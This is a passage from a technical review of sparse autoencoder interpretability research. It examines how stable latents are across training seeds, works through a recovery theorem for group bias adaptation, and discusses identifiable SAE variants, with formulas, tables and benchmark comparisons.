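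Stable and unstable latents also tended to respond to different things. Automatic explanations of unstable latents often described spelling, such as words starting with "Tor", while those of stable latents more often described phrases or grammatical roles. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the explanations alone.

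As a control, the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few latents were stable across a wide range of cosine thresholds. Agreement between runs therefore depends on structure that GPT-2 acquired in its own training, and is not just a by-product of SAE training or a shared data order. Automatic explanations could still score highly on the random model, so those scores would not have revealed the instability.

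The researchers also used the 96 runs to build a more stable dictionary. They pooled decoder directions from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 directions that reappeared most often. After brief training on about 2 million tokens, this SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. A dictionary built from the directions that reappeared least often did worse than an SAE trained from random weights for just as long.

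An SAE can therefore be stable without losing reconstruction quality, but this method requires training several SAEs to produce one. The final round of training also made some of the chosen latents less reproducible, so ordinary training doesn't necessarily preserve stable latents.

### Different directions in the same subspace

A latent from one run may be missing from another because the second run covered the same part of activation space with different directions. Suppose a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle. One SAE might cover the circle with several latents, and another might use the same arrangement rotated by 30 degrees. Both could reconstruct the points about equally well.

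*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) proposes this explanation for curved, multidimensional concepts in general. In its experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, SAEs spread such concepts over more latents than the concepts have dimensions. For example, several latents covered different but overlapping parts of the range of years. This shows that SAEs divide up these concepts, but not that SAEs trained with different seeds divide them differently.

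Gerasimov and colleagues have more direct evidence. They compared equally large groups of stable and unstable latents, measuring how many dimensions each group's decoder directions effectively fill. Unstable latents filled 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and stable ones about 80%. The subspace that best fitted one run's unstable latents fitted those of other runs almost as well, although the individual latents didn't match.

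This result shows that different runs place their unstable latents in similar regions, but not that these latents represent small multidimensional concepts. The unstable latents fill 450 to 500 dimensions, far more than a concept like the days of the week would need. Their subspaces would also agree if each run drew its unstable latents at random from the same uneven distribution of directions.

The researchers tested the proposed mechanism on synthetic data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which were confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the subspaces these latents spanned were more similar across runs than expected by chance.

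Rotation within the plane can't be the whole reason for that low figure. At the paper's usual threshold of 0.7, a latent matches anything within about 46 degrees on either side, which is a quarter of the circle. If each run placed 20 randomly oriented latents in the plane, the chance that none of them matched a given latent would be

$$0.75^{20} \approx 0.003$$

so nearly every latent would reappear. The trained SAEs must have put very few latents in the plane, or latents that pointed partly out of it. Rotation matters much more in higher dimensions. In ten dimensions, 20 random latents would include a match only about 15% of the time. A circle of weekdays is therefore unlikely to cause much instability at this threshold, but a concept with many dimensions could.

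### Which explanation fits the evidence?

Ghosh and colleagues proved that SAEs trained on different fractions of the same data will converge to the same directions if they share a training objective, have enough data and reach the lowest possible loss, and if only one dictionary has that loss. The same reasoning applies to different seeds. If two runs with the same objective still learn different latents, they have too little data about some features, at least one run has not reached the lowest loss, or several dictionaries have that loss.

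Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to local minima, where training gets stuck. Tang and colleagues' example with one shared latent and one dead latent shows that this can happen, and the 8% of latents that remained unstable after 10 billion tokens are consistent with it. But that example depends on a dead latent, and many unstable latents are active. Tang and colleagues also link partial minima to feature absorption, in which all the latents can be active. Paulo and Belrose found no sign of absorption in their own SAEs, though the usual test may miss it in feed-forward layers. Gerasimov and colleagues' pooled dictionary, which is more stable, had almost the same explained variance as an ordinary SAE, so if ordinary runs are stuck, they seem to be stuck at solutions that are nearly as good.

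The existence of several equally good dictionaries would explain this more naturally, and it doesn't require multidimensional concepts. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on synthetic data with only 80 features. The latents that best matched the true features had an average cosine of 0.95 with them, but two runs agreed at only 0.77. The 0.77 figure includes the 80 spare latents, which the data doesn't determine uniquely. If the 80 useful latents agreed across runs at 0.95, the spare ones would have to average 0.59.

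Song and colleagues also cite a theorem under which only one dictionary fits the data, and argue that it explains why TopK SAEs agree. The theorem requires perfect reconstruction and a special set of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ examples, where $n$ is the number of latents and $k$ the number active at once. Their smallest synthetic dataset, with $n = 16$ and $k = 3$, would need 940,800 examples, but they used 50,000. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the high agreement they observed there, let alone agreement on a language model.

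The remaining explanation is that some features provide too little training signal. In Song and colleagues' experiments on Pythia-160M, the average cosine similarity between matched latents rose from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most common. But similarity varied widely within most groups, so frequency poorly predicts how closely any single latent will match.

Lim and colleagues confirmed this by trying to predict which latents would reappear, using measurements from a single run. They scored each measurement by the probability that it ranked a random latent that reappeared above a random one that did not, so guessing would score 0.5. Activation frequency scored 0.61, while the increase in reconstruction error when an active latent was removed scored 0.80. Rarity therefore matters less than how much a latent contributes when it is active, which fits the results of switching latents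 off in GPT-2.

The best single predictor of a latent's stability, at 0.82, was how close its decoder direction was to its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Latents in crowded regions were more stable, although Lim and colleagues had expected them to be less stable because an SAE would have more freedom to rotate them. Matched latents were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match, so the matches were not accidents of crowding.

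This is evidence against the simplest version of the rotation explanation, but it doesn't rule out rotation in larger subspaces, where a latent can have many alternatives without having close neighbours.

The evidence best supports a combination of weak training signal and near-ties in the loss. Almost every run finds the directions that contribute a lot to reconstruction. For the rest, several arrangements have nearly the same loss, and the starting weights influence which one a run reaches. With more data, runs learn more of the same latents, but the 8% that remained unstable suggest that too little data is not the only cause.

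### Why agreement doesn't prove recovery

If two runs have both recovered a feature, their latents for it must be similar. Two latents that each lie within 23 degrees of the same feature are at most 46 degrees apart, so they match at a threshold of about 0.7. A latent with no match therefore either lies more than 23 degrees from every true feature or represents a feature that the other run missed. Spare latents may differ even when both runs recover every feature.

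But agreement between runs doesn't guarantee that the latents match the true features, because the training loss can favour the same mistake in every run. In the earlier hedging example with features that usually appeared together, the loss was lowest when the single latent tilted 40 degrees away from the general feature. If two runs reached this solution, their latents would have a cosine of 1 with each other but 0.76 with the general feature. Absorption and an L0 that is too low can cause shared errors in the same way. Based on synthetic experiments, Song and colleagues describe agreement between runs as a practical lower bound on recovery, but the hedging example shows that this bound can fail.

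Some of the agreement between runs may also come from the experimental setup. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all used the same data in the same order for every run, which probably makes latents easier to match. Shuffling the data differently for each run would test for this. It would not detect hedging or absorption, because these lower the loss in any data order.

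## What does the first recovery theorem for an SAE training algorithm prove?

A proof about how an SAE trains could show that it finds the true features, which agreement between runs can't. Chen and colleagues posted such a proof in June 2025 and revised it in 2026 for ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They call their method the first SAE algorithm with a theoretical recovery guarantee. Their proof covers training from random weights and allows more features than dimensions, whereas earlier analyses of autoencoders assumed weights already close to the true dictionary.

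The theorem guarantees at least one closely aligned latent per feature, but only with far more latents than the researchers needed in their simulations. It also doesn't identify which latents are closely aligned.

### What the data must look like

The theorem assumes the usual data model with non-negative coefficients. The squared coefficients of each activation sum to 1, and each feature vector has length about $\sqrt d$. In the simplest case, every activation contains exactly $s$ features chosen at random, each with coefficient $1/\sqrt s$. The table applies the conditions to one of the paper's simulation settings, with $n = 384$ features, $d = 100$ dimensions and $s = 3$.

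| Condition | What the theorem requires | Simplest case, $n = 384$, $s = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | At most $s$ features per activation, where $s$ stays fixed as $n$ grows | 3 |
| Strength | Each feature has a reasonably large coefficient on at least a small share of the activations that contain it | Always 0.58 |
| Balance | No feature is much rarer than the most common one | All appear on 0.78% of activations |
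| Co-occurrence | Among activations that contain one feature, any other feature appears on far fewer than $1/\sqrt n$ of them | 0.5%, against a limit of 5.1% |
| Directions | The entries of the feature vectors are independent draws from a normal distribution | Met by construction |

The co-occurrence condition excludes nested concepts. For example, "short" co-occurs with "starts with S" 100% of the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not separate such features, and give a minimal example. Suppose a general feature $a$ always appears with either $b$ or its opposite, so that the only activations are $a + b$ and $a - b$. An SAE with these two vectors as its decoder directions has zero loss and one active latent per activation, but no latent for $a$ or $b$.

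To test the limit, Chen and colleagues trained SAEs with 2,048 latents on data with 256 features in 48 dimensions. The share of features recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached $1/\sqrt{256}$, or about 6%. This fits the theory, but they tested only one value of $n$, so the results don't show whether the limit shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ or stays near 6% however many features there are.

### Finding a feature by averaging

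The 2025 version of the paper also proves the identifiability theorem described earlier, which needs no probability model. The theorem requires only that any two directions be nearly perpendicular, not that the directions be normally distributed, and it doesn't require knowing $n$.

The proof rests on a simple average. Take all the activations that contain feature $i$. In the simplest case with $n = 384$ and $s = 3$, their average is

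$$\frac{1}{\sqrt3}\left(v_i + \frac{2}{383}\sum_{j\neq i} v_j\right)$$

because each of the other 383 features is equally likely to fill one of the two remaining places. If the directions are random, the sum of the other 383 is only about $\sqrt{383} \approx 20$ times as long as a single feature. Multiplying by $2/383$ reduces it to about a tenth of the length of $v_i$. The average therefore lies about 6 degrees from the true direction, and it gets closer as $n$ grows.

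If a second set of features and codes describes the same data and also meets the conditions, the averages are the same vectors under both descriptions. Chen and colleagues show that each average must consist mainly of features from its own separate group in the second description. The second description therefore either has the same features as the first or splits some of them into pieces.

The theorem compares only descriptions that meet its conditions. A dictionary that breaks one of them may reproduce the data just as well, and the SAE's loss does not rule it out. The proof also can't be used to find features, since computing the average requires knowing which activations contain the feature.

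### Bias adaptation

The training method, called bias adaptation, controls how often each latent is active. A latent with weights $w$ and bias $b$ is active when $w\cdot x + b$ is positive, so lowering $b$ makes it active less often. An ordinary optimiser trains the weights to reduce reconstruction error, with no sparsity penalty, while a separate rule sets the biases.

About every 50 optimiser steps, the rule checks how often each latent has been active. If a latent exceeds its target frequency $p$, the rule lowers its bias by 1% of the largest value the latent has recently received. If a latent has been active on fewer than one input in a million, the rule raises its bias. All other biases stay unchanged, so the target acts as an upper limit. The full method, group bias adaptation, divides the latents into groups with different targets, such as 10%, 5% and 2.5%, to suit both common and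 rare features.

The theorem covers a simpler method in which all latents share one fixed negative bias and training changes only the weights. After each step, the method rescales every latent's weights to length 1. A smooth function $\phi$ replaces ReLU. The decoder multiplies its output by a scale $a$, which the analysis shrinks towards zero.

This last change matters most. Since the encoder and decoder share weights, the reconstruction is $a\sum_m \phi(w_m\cdot x + b)\,w_m$, and the loss becomes

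$$\tfrac12\|x - \hat x\|^2 = \tfrac12\|x\|^2 - a\sum_m (w_m\cdot x)\,\phi(w_m\cdot x + b) + \text{terms in } a^2$$

The products between different latents appear only in the $a^2$ terms, which become negligible compared with the other terms as $a$ shrinks. Each latent then trains independently of the others. Training moves each latent toward a direction in which it responds strongly to some of the data, and no longer optimizes for reconstructing activations.

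The gradient for a latent is a weighted sum of the activations on which it is active, with more weight on those that activate it more strongly. The theorem also requires a large learning rate, so each step nearly replaces the latent's weights with this sum. In effect, each step computes the average from the identifiability proof, using the latent's activity to estimate which activations contain its feature. The method works if the initial estimate is accurate enough for training to improve it.

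### The theorem

The appendix of the 2026 version states the conditions in terms of the bias. Let $h$ be the coefficient strength of the weakest feature, and let $h_*$ measure how large coefficients tend to get across all features. For small constants that the formulas here leave out, the theorem requires

$$M \gtrsim n\,e^{b^2/(2h^2)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac1n \lesssim e^{-b^2/2} \lesssim \min\left\{n^{-(1+h_*^2)/2},\; n^{-2h_*^2},\; \frac dn\right\}$$

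where $M$ is the number of latents. The symbol $\gtrsim$ means "at least, ignoring powers of $\log n$". In the simplest case, $h$ and $h_*$ both equal $1/\sqrt s$. The activation frequency $p$ is roughly $e^{-b^2/2}$, so the conditions become

$$M \gtrsim n\,p^{-s} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac1n \lesssim p \lesssim \min\left\{n^{-(1+1/s)/2},\; n^{-2/s},\; \frac dn\right\}$$

(The displayed formula in the paper's main text omits the minus sign in $p^{-s}$, but the explanation below it and the appendix include it.)

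If these conditions and the data conditions hold, then with high probability every feature has at least one latent whose cosine similarity with it approaches 1 as $n$ grows. This takes a fixed number of steps regardless of the problem's size, but each step uses the whole dataset, so the count isn't comparable to the many thousands of small steps in ordinary SAE training. If only some features meet the conditions on width and strength, the guarantee still holds for those features.

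The theorem doesn't apply when $s$ is 1 or 2. With $s = 2$, for example, $n^{-2/s}$ equals $1/n$, and the constants omitted above make the upper limit smaller than the lower one. Features should be easier to recover when fewer are active, so this restriction probably comes from the proof technique rather than a weakness of the method.

### Why the proof works

The proof starts with the random initial weights. The inner product of a latent's initial weights with each feature behaves like a draw from a standard normal distribution. Feature $i$ enters an activation with coefficient $1/\sqrt s$, so it can activate the latent on its own if this inner product is above $|b|\sqrt s$. A normal draw is that large with probability roughly $e^{-b^2s/2}$. With about $e^{b^2s/2}$ latents for every feature, each feature is likely to have one that it can activate at initialization, which explains the width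 condition.

The same latent must not respond to any other feature by accident. Chen and colleagues show that the lucky latents' inner products with all other features stay below about $2\sqrt{\log n}$. Keeping these inner products below the threshold gives the limit $n^{-2/s}$ on the activation frequency.

The next step tracks the pre-activation, which is a latent's value before the function $\phi$ is applied. At the start, pre-activations across the dataset are normally distributed, so a fixed bias gives a known activation frequency. They stay close to normal over the first few training steps. Training makes the weights depend on the features, which could distort the distribution, but each step depends on the features only through one weighted sum, so most of their randomness remains after a few steps. This argument requires normally distributed features and a small number of steps. The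 proof also uses special inequalities to control the noise, because activations that share features aren't independent.

The last part shows that a good start improves quickly. Let $f$ be the share of activations that contain the feature, and let $\alpha$ be the cosine between the latent and the feature. Activations that contain the feature pull the latent towards it with a total weight proportional to $fd\alpha$. The factor $\alpha$ appears because a better-aligned latent responds to them more strongly. Activations that excite the latent by chance pull it back towards its current direction, with a weight proportional to $p$. Leaving out noise and constants, the two pulls give

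$$\frac{1}{\alpha_{\text{new}}} \le 1 + \frac{p}{fd}\cdot\frac{1}{\alpha_{\text{old}}}$$

In the table's setting with $p = 0.01$, the bias is $-2.33$. The lucky latent starts with an inner product of about $2.33\sqrt3 = 4.03$. The feature has length 10, so the starting cosine is about 0.40. The ratio $p/(fd)$ is 0.013, and one step raises the cosine to at least 0.97.

The researchers argue that the result doesn't depend much on the normal distribution, because their simulations behaved as predicted with features drawn uniformly from a sphere. This is a weak test, because rescaling normally distributed vectors to equal length produces exactly such features, and in high dimensions their lengths are nearly equal to begin with. The simulations therefore don't show what happens when features cluster or line up with one another.

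### Which activation frequencies work?

A latent that has learned a feature is naturally active about as often as the feature is present. Chen and colleagues prove something less obvious, that choosing a suitable frequency in advance helps an untrained latent find the feature. They call this neuron resonance. For large $s$, and ignoring powers of $\log n$, the suitable range is

$$f \lesssim p \lesssim \min\{\sqrt f,\; df\}$$

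If $p$ is below $f$, the latent can't be active on every activation that contains its feature. The limit $df$ comes from the formula for $\alpha$, where chance activations outweigh the feature if $p$ is above $df$. The limit $\sqrt f$ comes from bounding the noise that other features add.

With only three active features, the range is narrower than this formula gives. In the 384-feature example, $f$ is 0.78% and $\sqrt f$ is about 9%, but the exact condition caps the range at $n^{-2/3}$, or 1.9%. The simulations use 1%, which is within this range.

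The researchers tested the range by training SAEs at many combinations of $p$ and $d$, always with $s = 3$. With 128 features and 512 latents, recovery succeeded over a wide range of frequencies above $f$. With 65,536 features and about 262,000 latents, it succeeded only in a narrow band, which shrank as the number of dimensions fell. Both results agree qualitatively with the theory.

They are less informative about where the narrow band begins. The paper puts the change at $d = \sqrt n$, where the limits $\sqrt f$ and $df$ cross, which is 256 for the larger dataset. For $s = 3$, the theorem's own limits cross at $d = n^{1/3}$, or about 40. The 2025 version also reports successful recovery at some frequencies outside the predicted range. This is consistent with the theorem, whose conditions are sufficient for recovery but may not be necessary.

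Where the change occurs affects how carefully practitioners would need to choose $p$. The researchers expect real data to fall in the narrow-band case because language models have many more features than dimensions. But under the $\sqrt n$ rule, $n$ must exceed $d^2$, not just $d$. For activations with 1,536 dimensions, that means more than about 2.4 million features.

In a different experiment, every target was too low. It used 128 features in 42 dimensions. Half of the activations contained 3 features and the other half contained 20, and each feature appeared in about 9% of activations. The table gives the share of features for which SAEs with 8,192 latents had a latent whose cosine similarity to the feature was at least 0.9.

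| Training method | Features recovered |
|---|---|
| Group bias adaptation, targets from 0.1% to 50% | 100% |
| Group bias adaptation, targets from 0.1% to 1% | 3.9% |
| TopK, $K = 20$ | 98.4% |
| TopK, $K = 30$ | 24.2% |
| TopK, $K = 50$ | 23.4% |

Group bias adaptation failed when all its targets were below the features' frequency, as the theory predicts. Using a wide range of targets avoided this failure without requiring knowledge of that frequency. The comparison with TopK is less conclusive because the average activation contained 11.5 features and the researchers tried no $K$ below 20. The results show only that TopK performs worse when $K$ is too high.

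### Do groups extend the guarantee to rare features?

Groups exist because features differ in frequency and no single target suits them all. The proof extends easily to several groups because latents in the simplified method don't interact, so each group can be analysed separately. Each group meant to recover features must then be wide enough by itself.

However, the extension keeps the balance condition, which requires that no feature be much rarer than the most common one. The theorem therefore doesn't cover data in which some features are much rarer than others, which is the case the researchers designed the groups to handle.

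Their evidence for that situation comes from simulations in which they made half of the features rarer than the other half and trained SAEs with 1,024 latents. With a single target, recovery dropped considerably once the rare features were less than 0.3 times as frequent as the common ones. With four groups, the SAE still found many of the rare features when they were less than a tenth as frequent. When the features differed in strength instead of frequency, groups gave no clear advantage, and both methods recovered strong features more reliably than weak ones.

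### How many latents does the theorem require?

For $n = 384$, $s = 3$ and $p = 0.01$, the width condition gives

$$M \gtrsim 384 \times 100^3 \approx 3.8 \times 10^8$$

The simulations with these settings used 1,024 latents, about 375,000 times fewer.

The exact ratio means little, because the theorem omits constants and powers of $\log n$. The condition written in terms of the bias requires $384\,e^{3b^2/2}$, or about 1.3 million latents. The two versions of the condition are equivalent up to the omitted factors, but at this size they differ by a factor of 300. Even the smaller figure, 1.3 million, is over 1,000 times the number of latents in the simulations.

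Even at the highest permitted frequency $p$, where the required width is lowest, $s = 3$ still requires about $n^3$ latents, or 57 million here. The required width also grows exponentially with the number of active features. At $p = 0.01$, each additional active feature multiplies it by 100. In simulations with different values of $s$, the required width also grew roughly exponentially, but from a much lower starting point.

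Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to interactions between latents, which the theorem leaves out. In their simulations the output scale was 1, so the latents trained together on the reconstruction error. Once one latent has learned a feature, its contribution removes that feature from the error. Learning the same feature again would then do little to reduce the error, so other latents can move towards features that are still missing. Without interactions, many latents may converge on the same feature, and learning each feature depends on a latent happening to start close to it.

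This explanation is plausible but unproven, and the paper leaves the analysis of interacting latents to future work. That analysis would also have to address feature hedging and absorption, which both arise because latents jointly reconstruct the input. Sending the output scale to zero removes these problems from the theory, along with the benefits of interaction.

### Which latents does the guarantee cover?

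The theorem guarantees that every feature has a matching latent, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular latent matches a feature. In the example, it guarantees 384 matching latents out of 380 million, or about one in a million. The others may also match features, mix several features, or point in arbitrary directions. The proof identifies the matching latents by comparing their starting weights with the true features, which nobody can do for a language model. Someone inspecting a particular latent therefore can't use the theorem to decide whether to trust it.

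The recovery rate used in the simulations has the same limitation, since it ignores latents that match no feature. In the experiment with 128 features and 8,192 latents, the score could be perfect even if more than 8,000 latents matched no feature.

The leftover latents may do little harm in practice. In one simulation with 4,096 features and 16,384 latents, an SAE trained with group bias adaptation recovered nearly every feature. About three latents were active on each input, matching the true number of active features, and Chen and colleagues report that the leftover latents stayed mostly silent. If this held more generally, users could discard the latents that are rarely active. But the theorem doesn't imply that it would, and discarding those latents could also remove real features that are rare.

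A matching direction also doesn't guarantee a correct code. Suppose a latent in the 384-feature example points exactly along its feature and keeps the fixed bias of $-2.33$. When the feature is present, the latent receives about 5.8 before the bias, so it is almost always active. When the feature is absent, interference from other features still exceeds 2.33 about 1% of the time. Because the feature appears in only 0.78% of inputs, more than half of the inputs that activate the latent don't contain it. The latent's values on these false alarms average about a tenth of its values on real occurrences, so a higher threshold would remove most of the false alarms. But bias adaptation would raise the threshold only until the latent was active on 1% of inputs, and about a fifth of those would still be false alarms.

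## Do methods built on theory keep their advantage on real language models?

Methods built on theory keep only a small part of their advantage on real language models. Four groups have turned their theorems into training methods, and all four methods beat ordinary SAEs on synthetic data. On language models, one performs about as well as TopK, and another makes the codes slightly less reproducible than TopK does. A third improves interpretability scores, but with weights that contradict its own theory. The fourth was introduced with tests on image embeddings, not on a language model.

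### How group bias adaptation works in practice

In group bias adaptation (GBA), an ordinary optimiser trains the weights and a separate rule adjusts the biases. Chen and colleagues divide the latents into ten equal groups by default, with target frequencies that fall by a constant factor from each group to the next, for example from 10% in the first group to 0.01% in the last. They scale every activation to the same length and keep all biases between −1 and 0. When the rule raises the bias of a latent that was almost never active, the step is proportional to the average of the largest values in its group, because a latent that stayed off has no positive values from which to calculate a step.

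The proof requires a smooth activation function, but on language models GBA uses JumpReLU, which jumps at its threshold. GBA uses it because the bias then only sets the threshold, whereas with ReLU a bias of −0.3 would also subtract 0.3 from every active latent, shrinking them much as an L1 penalty does.

In the earlier synthetic test where GBA recovered every feature, TopK's poor results at high $K$ depend on the cutoff for recovery, a cosine of 0.9. With $K = 50$, TopK recovered 23.4% of the features at that cutoff but 94.5% at a cutoff of 0.8. Most of its latents therefore still pointed roughly toward their features, at an angle of 26 to 37 degrees. When all of GBA's targets were too low, it recovered only 38.3% of the features even at the 0.8 cutoff.

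### GBA on Qwen and Gemma

Chen and colleagues trained SAEs with about 66,000 latents on the feed-forward outputs of Qwen2.5-1.5B at three layers, using GitHub code and Wikipedia articles. With the same share of latents active, GBA reconstructed activations about as well as TopK. Both did better than L1 SAEs and bias adaptation with a single group. The single-group method is the closest to the theorem, so the theorem doesn't explain the benefit of using several groups, which GBA's good results depend on.

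The paper also describes GBA as significantly more consistent across seeds than TopK. In six runs of each method, about 240 of GBA's 66,000 latents (0.37%) had a counterpart in another run with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with about 210 (0.32%) for TopK. The difference was steady across the 15 pairs of runs, but more than 99% of latents had no such counterpart with either method. The cutoff is much stricter than the 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose used, so these figures can't be compared directly with their 42%.

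Among the tenth of latents with the highest maximum activation (about 6,600 latents), the shares were 3.66% and 3.17%. That is about 240 and 210 latents, the same as in the whole SAE, so practically all the reproducible latents are among the most strongly activating ones. L1 SAEs were more consistent than GBA by most of the paper's measures, and GBA was more consistent only among the 30 or so latents with the strongest activations.

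For a broader comparison, the researchers trained a GBA SAE on Gemma-2-2B and ran SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs. They compared it with six SAEs of other designs that the makers of SAEBench had already trained. The GBA SAE had an average L0 of 309, and the others ranged from 305 to 469.

| Measure | GBA | TopK | Best of the six others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.902 | 0.859 | 0.871 |
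| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.004 | 0.027 | 0.016 |
| Latents that are not dead | 97% | 87% | 92% |
| Sparse probing | 0.956 | 0.958 | 0.959 |
| Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier | 0.296 | 0.332 | 0.332 |
| Disturbing one concept's classifier but not others | 0.184 | 0.213 | 0.312 |
| Changing one attribute of an entity but not others | 0.737 | 0.725 | 0.764 |

GBA led on reconstruction, absorption and dead latents. It was average or below average on most of the tests that intervene on latents, and its probing score was the lowest of the seven, though by a tiny margin. Even if the benchmark's scores are accurate, the differences between them probably don't come from the training method alone, because different teams trained the SAEs.

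The most striking result is the absorption score, which the theorem doesn't predict because it excludes the nested concepts that cause absorption. Chen and colleagues nonetheless present the benchmark as support for their theory. A simpler explanation may be that GBA uses the same direction to detect a feature and to reconstruct it. In the earlier example of absorption, the latent for "starts with S" had the decoder direction $v_1$ but the encoder weights $v_1 - v_2$, which is impossible with shared weights. Most SAEs of the other six designs train the encoder and decoder separately. To find out whether the frequency targets matter, one would have to test a TopK SAE with shared weights on the same benchmark.

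### Is GBA nearly free of tuning?

Chen and colleagues call GBA "nearly tuning-free" and give a rule for choosing its settings. The highest target should be 50%, because an untrained latent with no bias is active on about half of all inputs. The lowest should be between 0.1% and 0.01%, and there should be at least ten groups. When they varied these settings on one layer of Qwen, loss and sparsity barely changed once there were ten groups and the highest target was 50%.

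The average target may explain much of this. With targets from 50% to 0.1%, the average is 17% for three groups, 10% for ten and 9% for twenty, so using more than ten groups hardly changes how active the SAE is allowed to be.

The targets are also very loose. An average of 10% would allow about 6,600 active latents per input in an SAE of this size. Even targets ranging from 10% to 0.01% would allow about 1,200, four times the L0 of the Gemma SAE. The targets act as upper limits that most latents stay well below, and something else in training determines the actual L0. To get an L0 of 50, a user would have to find suitable settings by trial and error, whereas a TopK user can set $K = 50$.

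The rule replaces a sensitive choice with less sensitive ones, and setting the highest target at 50% protects against the failure seen on synthetic data. But so far the evidence for the rule covers only loss and sparsity. The experiment doesn't compare the latents the SAE learned under different settings, and the earlier results on L0 show that reconstruction can be good even when the latents are wrong.

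### When one dictionary allows several codes

Nelson and colleagues aim for agreement between runs, in the codes as well as the dictionary. A small example shows how two SAEs with the same dictionary can still disagree about the code. Take four unit vectors in a plane:

$$d_1 = (1,0), \quad d_2 = (0,1), \quad d_3 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}(2,1), \quad d_4 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}(1,2)$$

The activation $(3,3)$ equals both $3d_1 + 3d_2$ and $\sqrt5\,d_3 + \sqrt5\,d_4$. Both codes are exact and use two latents, but they have no latent in common. The impossibility theorem extends this example to larger numbers of active latents.

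The theorem is weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract, which describes it as a proof that SAEs are highly unstable. The proof constructs a dictionary whose directions all lie in a space with only as many dimensions as there are active latents, but it doesn't imply that training produces such a dictionary.

To rule out such cases, Nelson and colleagues require restricted isometry, but only for combinations of latents that occur in the data. If two activations are drawn at random, the restricted isometry inequality must hold, for some $\delta$, for every code that uses only latents active on at least one of them. The four vectors above fail this condition because the code $(3, 3, -\sqrt5, -\sqrt5)$ is nonzero but decodes to zero.

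The theorem applies to two SAEs that satisfy this condition with $\delta$ below 1. It also requires latents to occur in varied combinations and with varied strengths. If both SAEs reconstruct almost every activation closely enough, their dictionaries and codes nearly agree, up to order and sign, and the disagreement vanishes as the reconstruction error goes to zero. After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, with help from GPT-6 Astra. They found that the condition on varied strengths was too weak and corrected it. The Lean proof covers a version of the theorem without the probability statements.

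"Closely enough" turns out to be very demanding. Even if co-active directions were exactly perpendicular, the formal statement would allow an error of at most about

$$\frac{1}{24\sqrt k}$$

of an activation's length, where $k$ is the number of active latents. For $k = 40$, the value in the experiments, that is 0.7%. The best SAE in the paper had a mean squared error of 0.148 on Pythia-160M, which is an error of about 38% of the activation's length. Its best result on synthetic data was about 3%, still several times too large. The theorem gives a reason to expect more agreement as reconstruction improves, but it guarantees nothing about any of the SAEs that the researchers trained.

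### Building the identifiable SAE

The identifiable SAE (iSAE) modifies TopK in stages. The first change is AbsTopK, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2025. AbsTopK keeps the $k$ values with the largest magnitude, whether positive or negative, so one latent can represent both a direction and its opposite.

The second change is a penalty on overlap. For a set $S$ of latents that may be active together, it equals

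$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \neq j \in S} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2$$

To avoid comparing pairs of inputs, training sets $S$ to the $2k$ latents with the largest values on a single input. On Pythia-160M, the penalty reduced the average overlap from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the value of about 0.103 expected for 80 random directions in 768 dimensions. But the theorem depends on the worst combination, not the average. Two identical directions among the 80 would violate the theorem's condition while adding only 0.025 to the average overlap.

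The third change, made in the iSAE-ME variant, is to use Gregor and LeCun's multistep encoder with five steps and AbsTopK as the nonlinearity. Training on 512 million tokens took about five hours, compared with four for TopK.

### Near-perfect agreement that disappears on Pythia

Nelson and colleagues compared two runs by matching their latents one-to-one by decoder direction, then dividing the number of latents active in both runs by the number active in either. This ratio, the overlap, is 1 when the runs always choose the same latents. If each run has 40 active latents, an overlap of 0.4 means they share about 23.

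The synthetic data had 4,096 random feature directions in 768 dimensions. The Pythia SAEs had the same dimensions and the same number of latents.

| SAE | Overlap, synthetic | Overlap, Pythia-160M | Squared error, synthetic | Squared error, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.447 | 0.166 |
| AbsTopK | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.318 | 0.177 |
| iSAE (adds the overlap penalty) | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.318 | 0.179 |
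| iSAE-ME (adds the multistep encoder) | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.001 | 0.148 |

On synthetic data, two runs of the complete method, iSAE-ME, were almost identical. On Pythia, it had the lowest reconstruction error but also the lowest overlap between runs, slightly below ordinary TopK. The result was similar on DINOv2, an image model, where the overlap was 0.356 for iSAE-ME and 0.519 for TopK.

The synthetic comparison was unfair to TopK because the true coefficients were equally likely to be positive or negative, and a TopK latent can only be positive. A TopK SAE would therefore have needed two latents per feature, or 8,192 in total, but it had 4,096. On Pythia, TopK reconstructed activations slightly better than AbsTopK did, so the lack of negative values seems to matter much less there.

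The overlap penalty comes more directly from the theorem than any other part of the method, but its effects were mixed. It made no difference on random directions, where co-active latents already overlapped little. It raised agreement from 0.393 to 0.497 when the true directions formed clusters, and from 0.524 to 0.585 on DINOv2. On Pythia, it lowered agreement from 0.631 to 0.526, so the most stable SAE there was the one with the simplest change.

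The researchers also discarded the encoder and computed codes from each trained dictionary with a standard greedy solver. With this solver, the penalty raised the overlap on Pythia from 0.398 to 0.472, though the trained encoder did not benefit in the same way. The solver result supports the theoretical claim that better-separated directions make codes easier to determine.

On Pythia, the multistep encoder did better than TopK on one measure, the average difference between the codes of two runs relative to their size. This was 0.297 for iSAE-ME and 0.492 for TopK. The iSAE-ME runs shared slightly fewer active latents, but their codes were closer overall, presumably because they differed mostly in weak latents. iSAE-ME had no such advantage on DINOv2.

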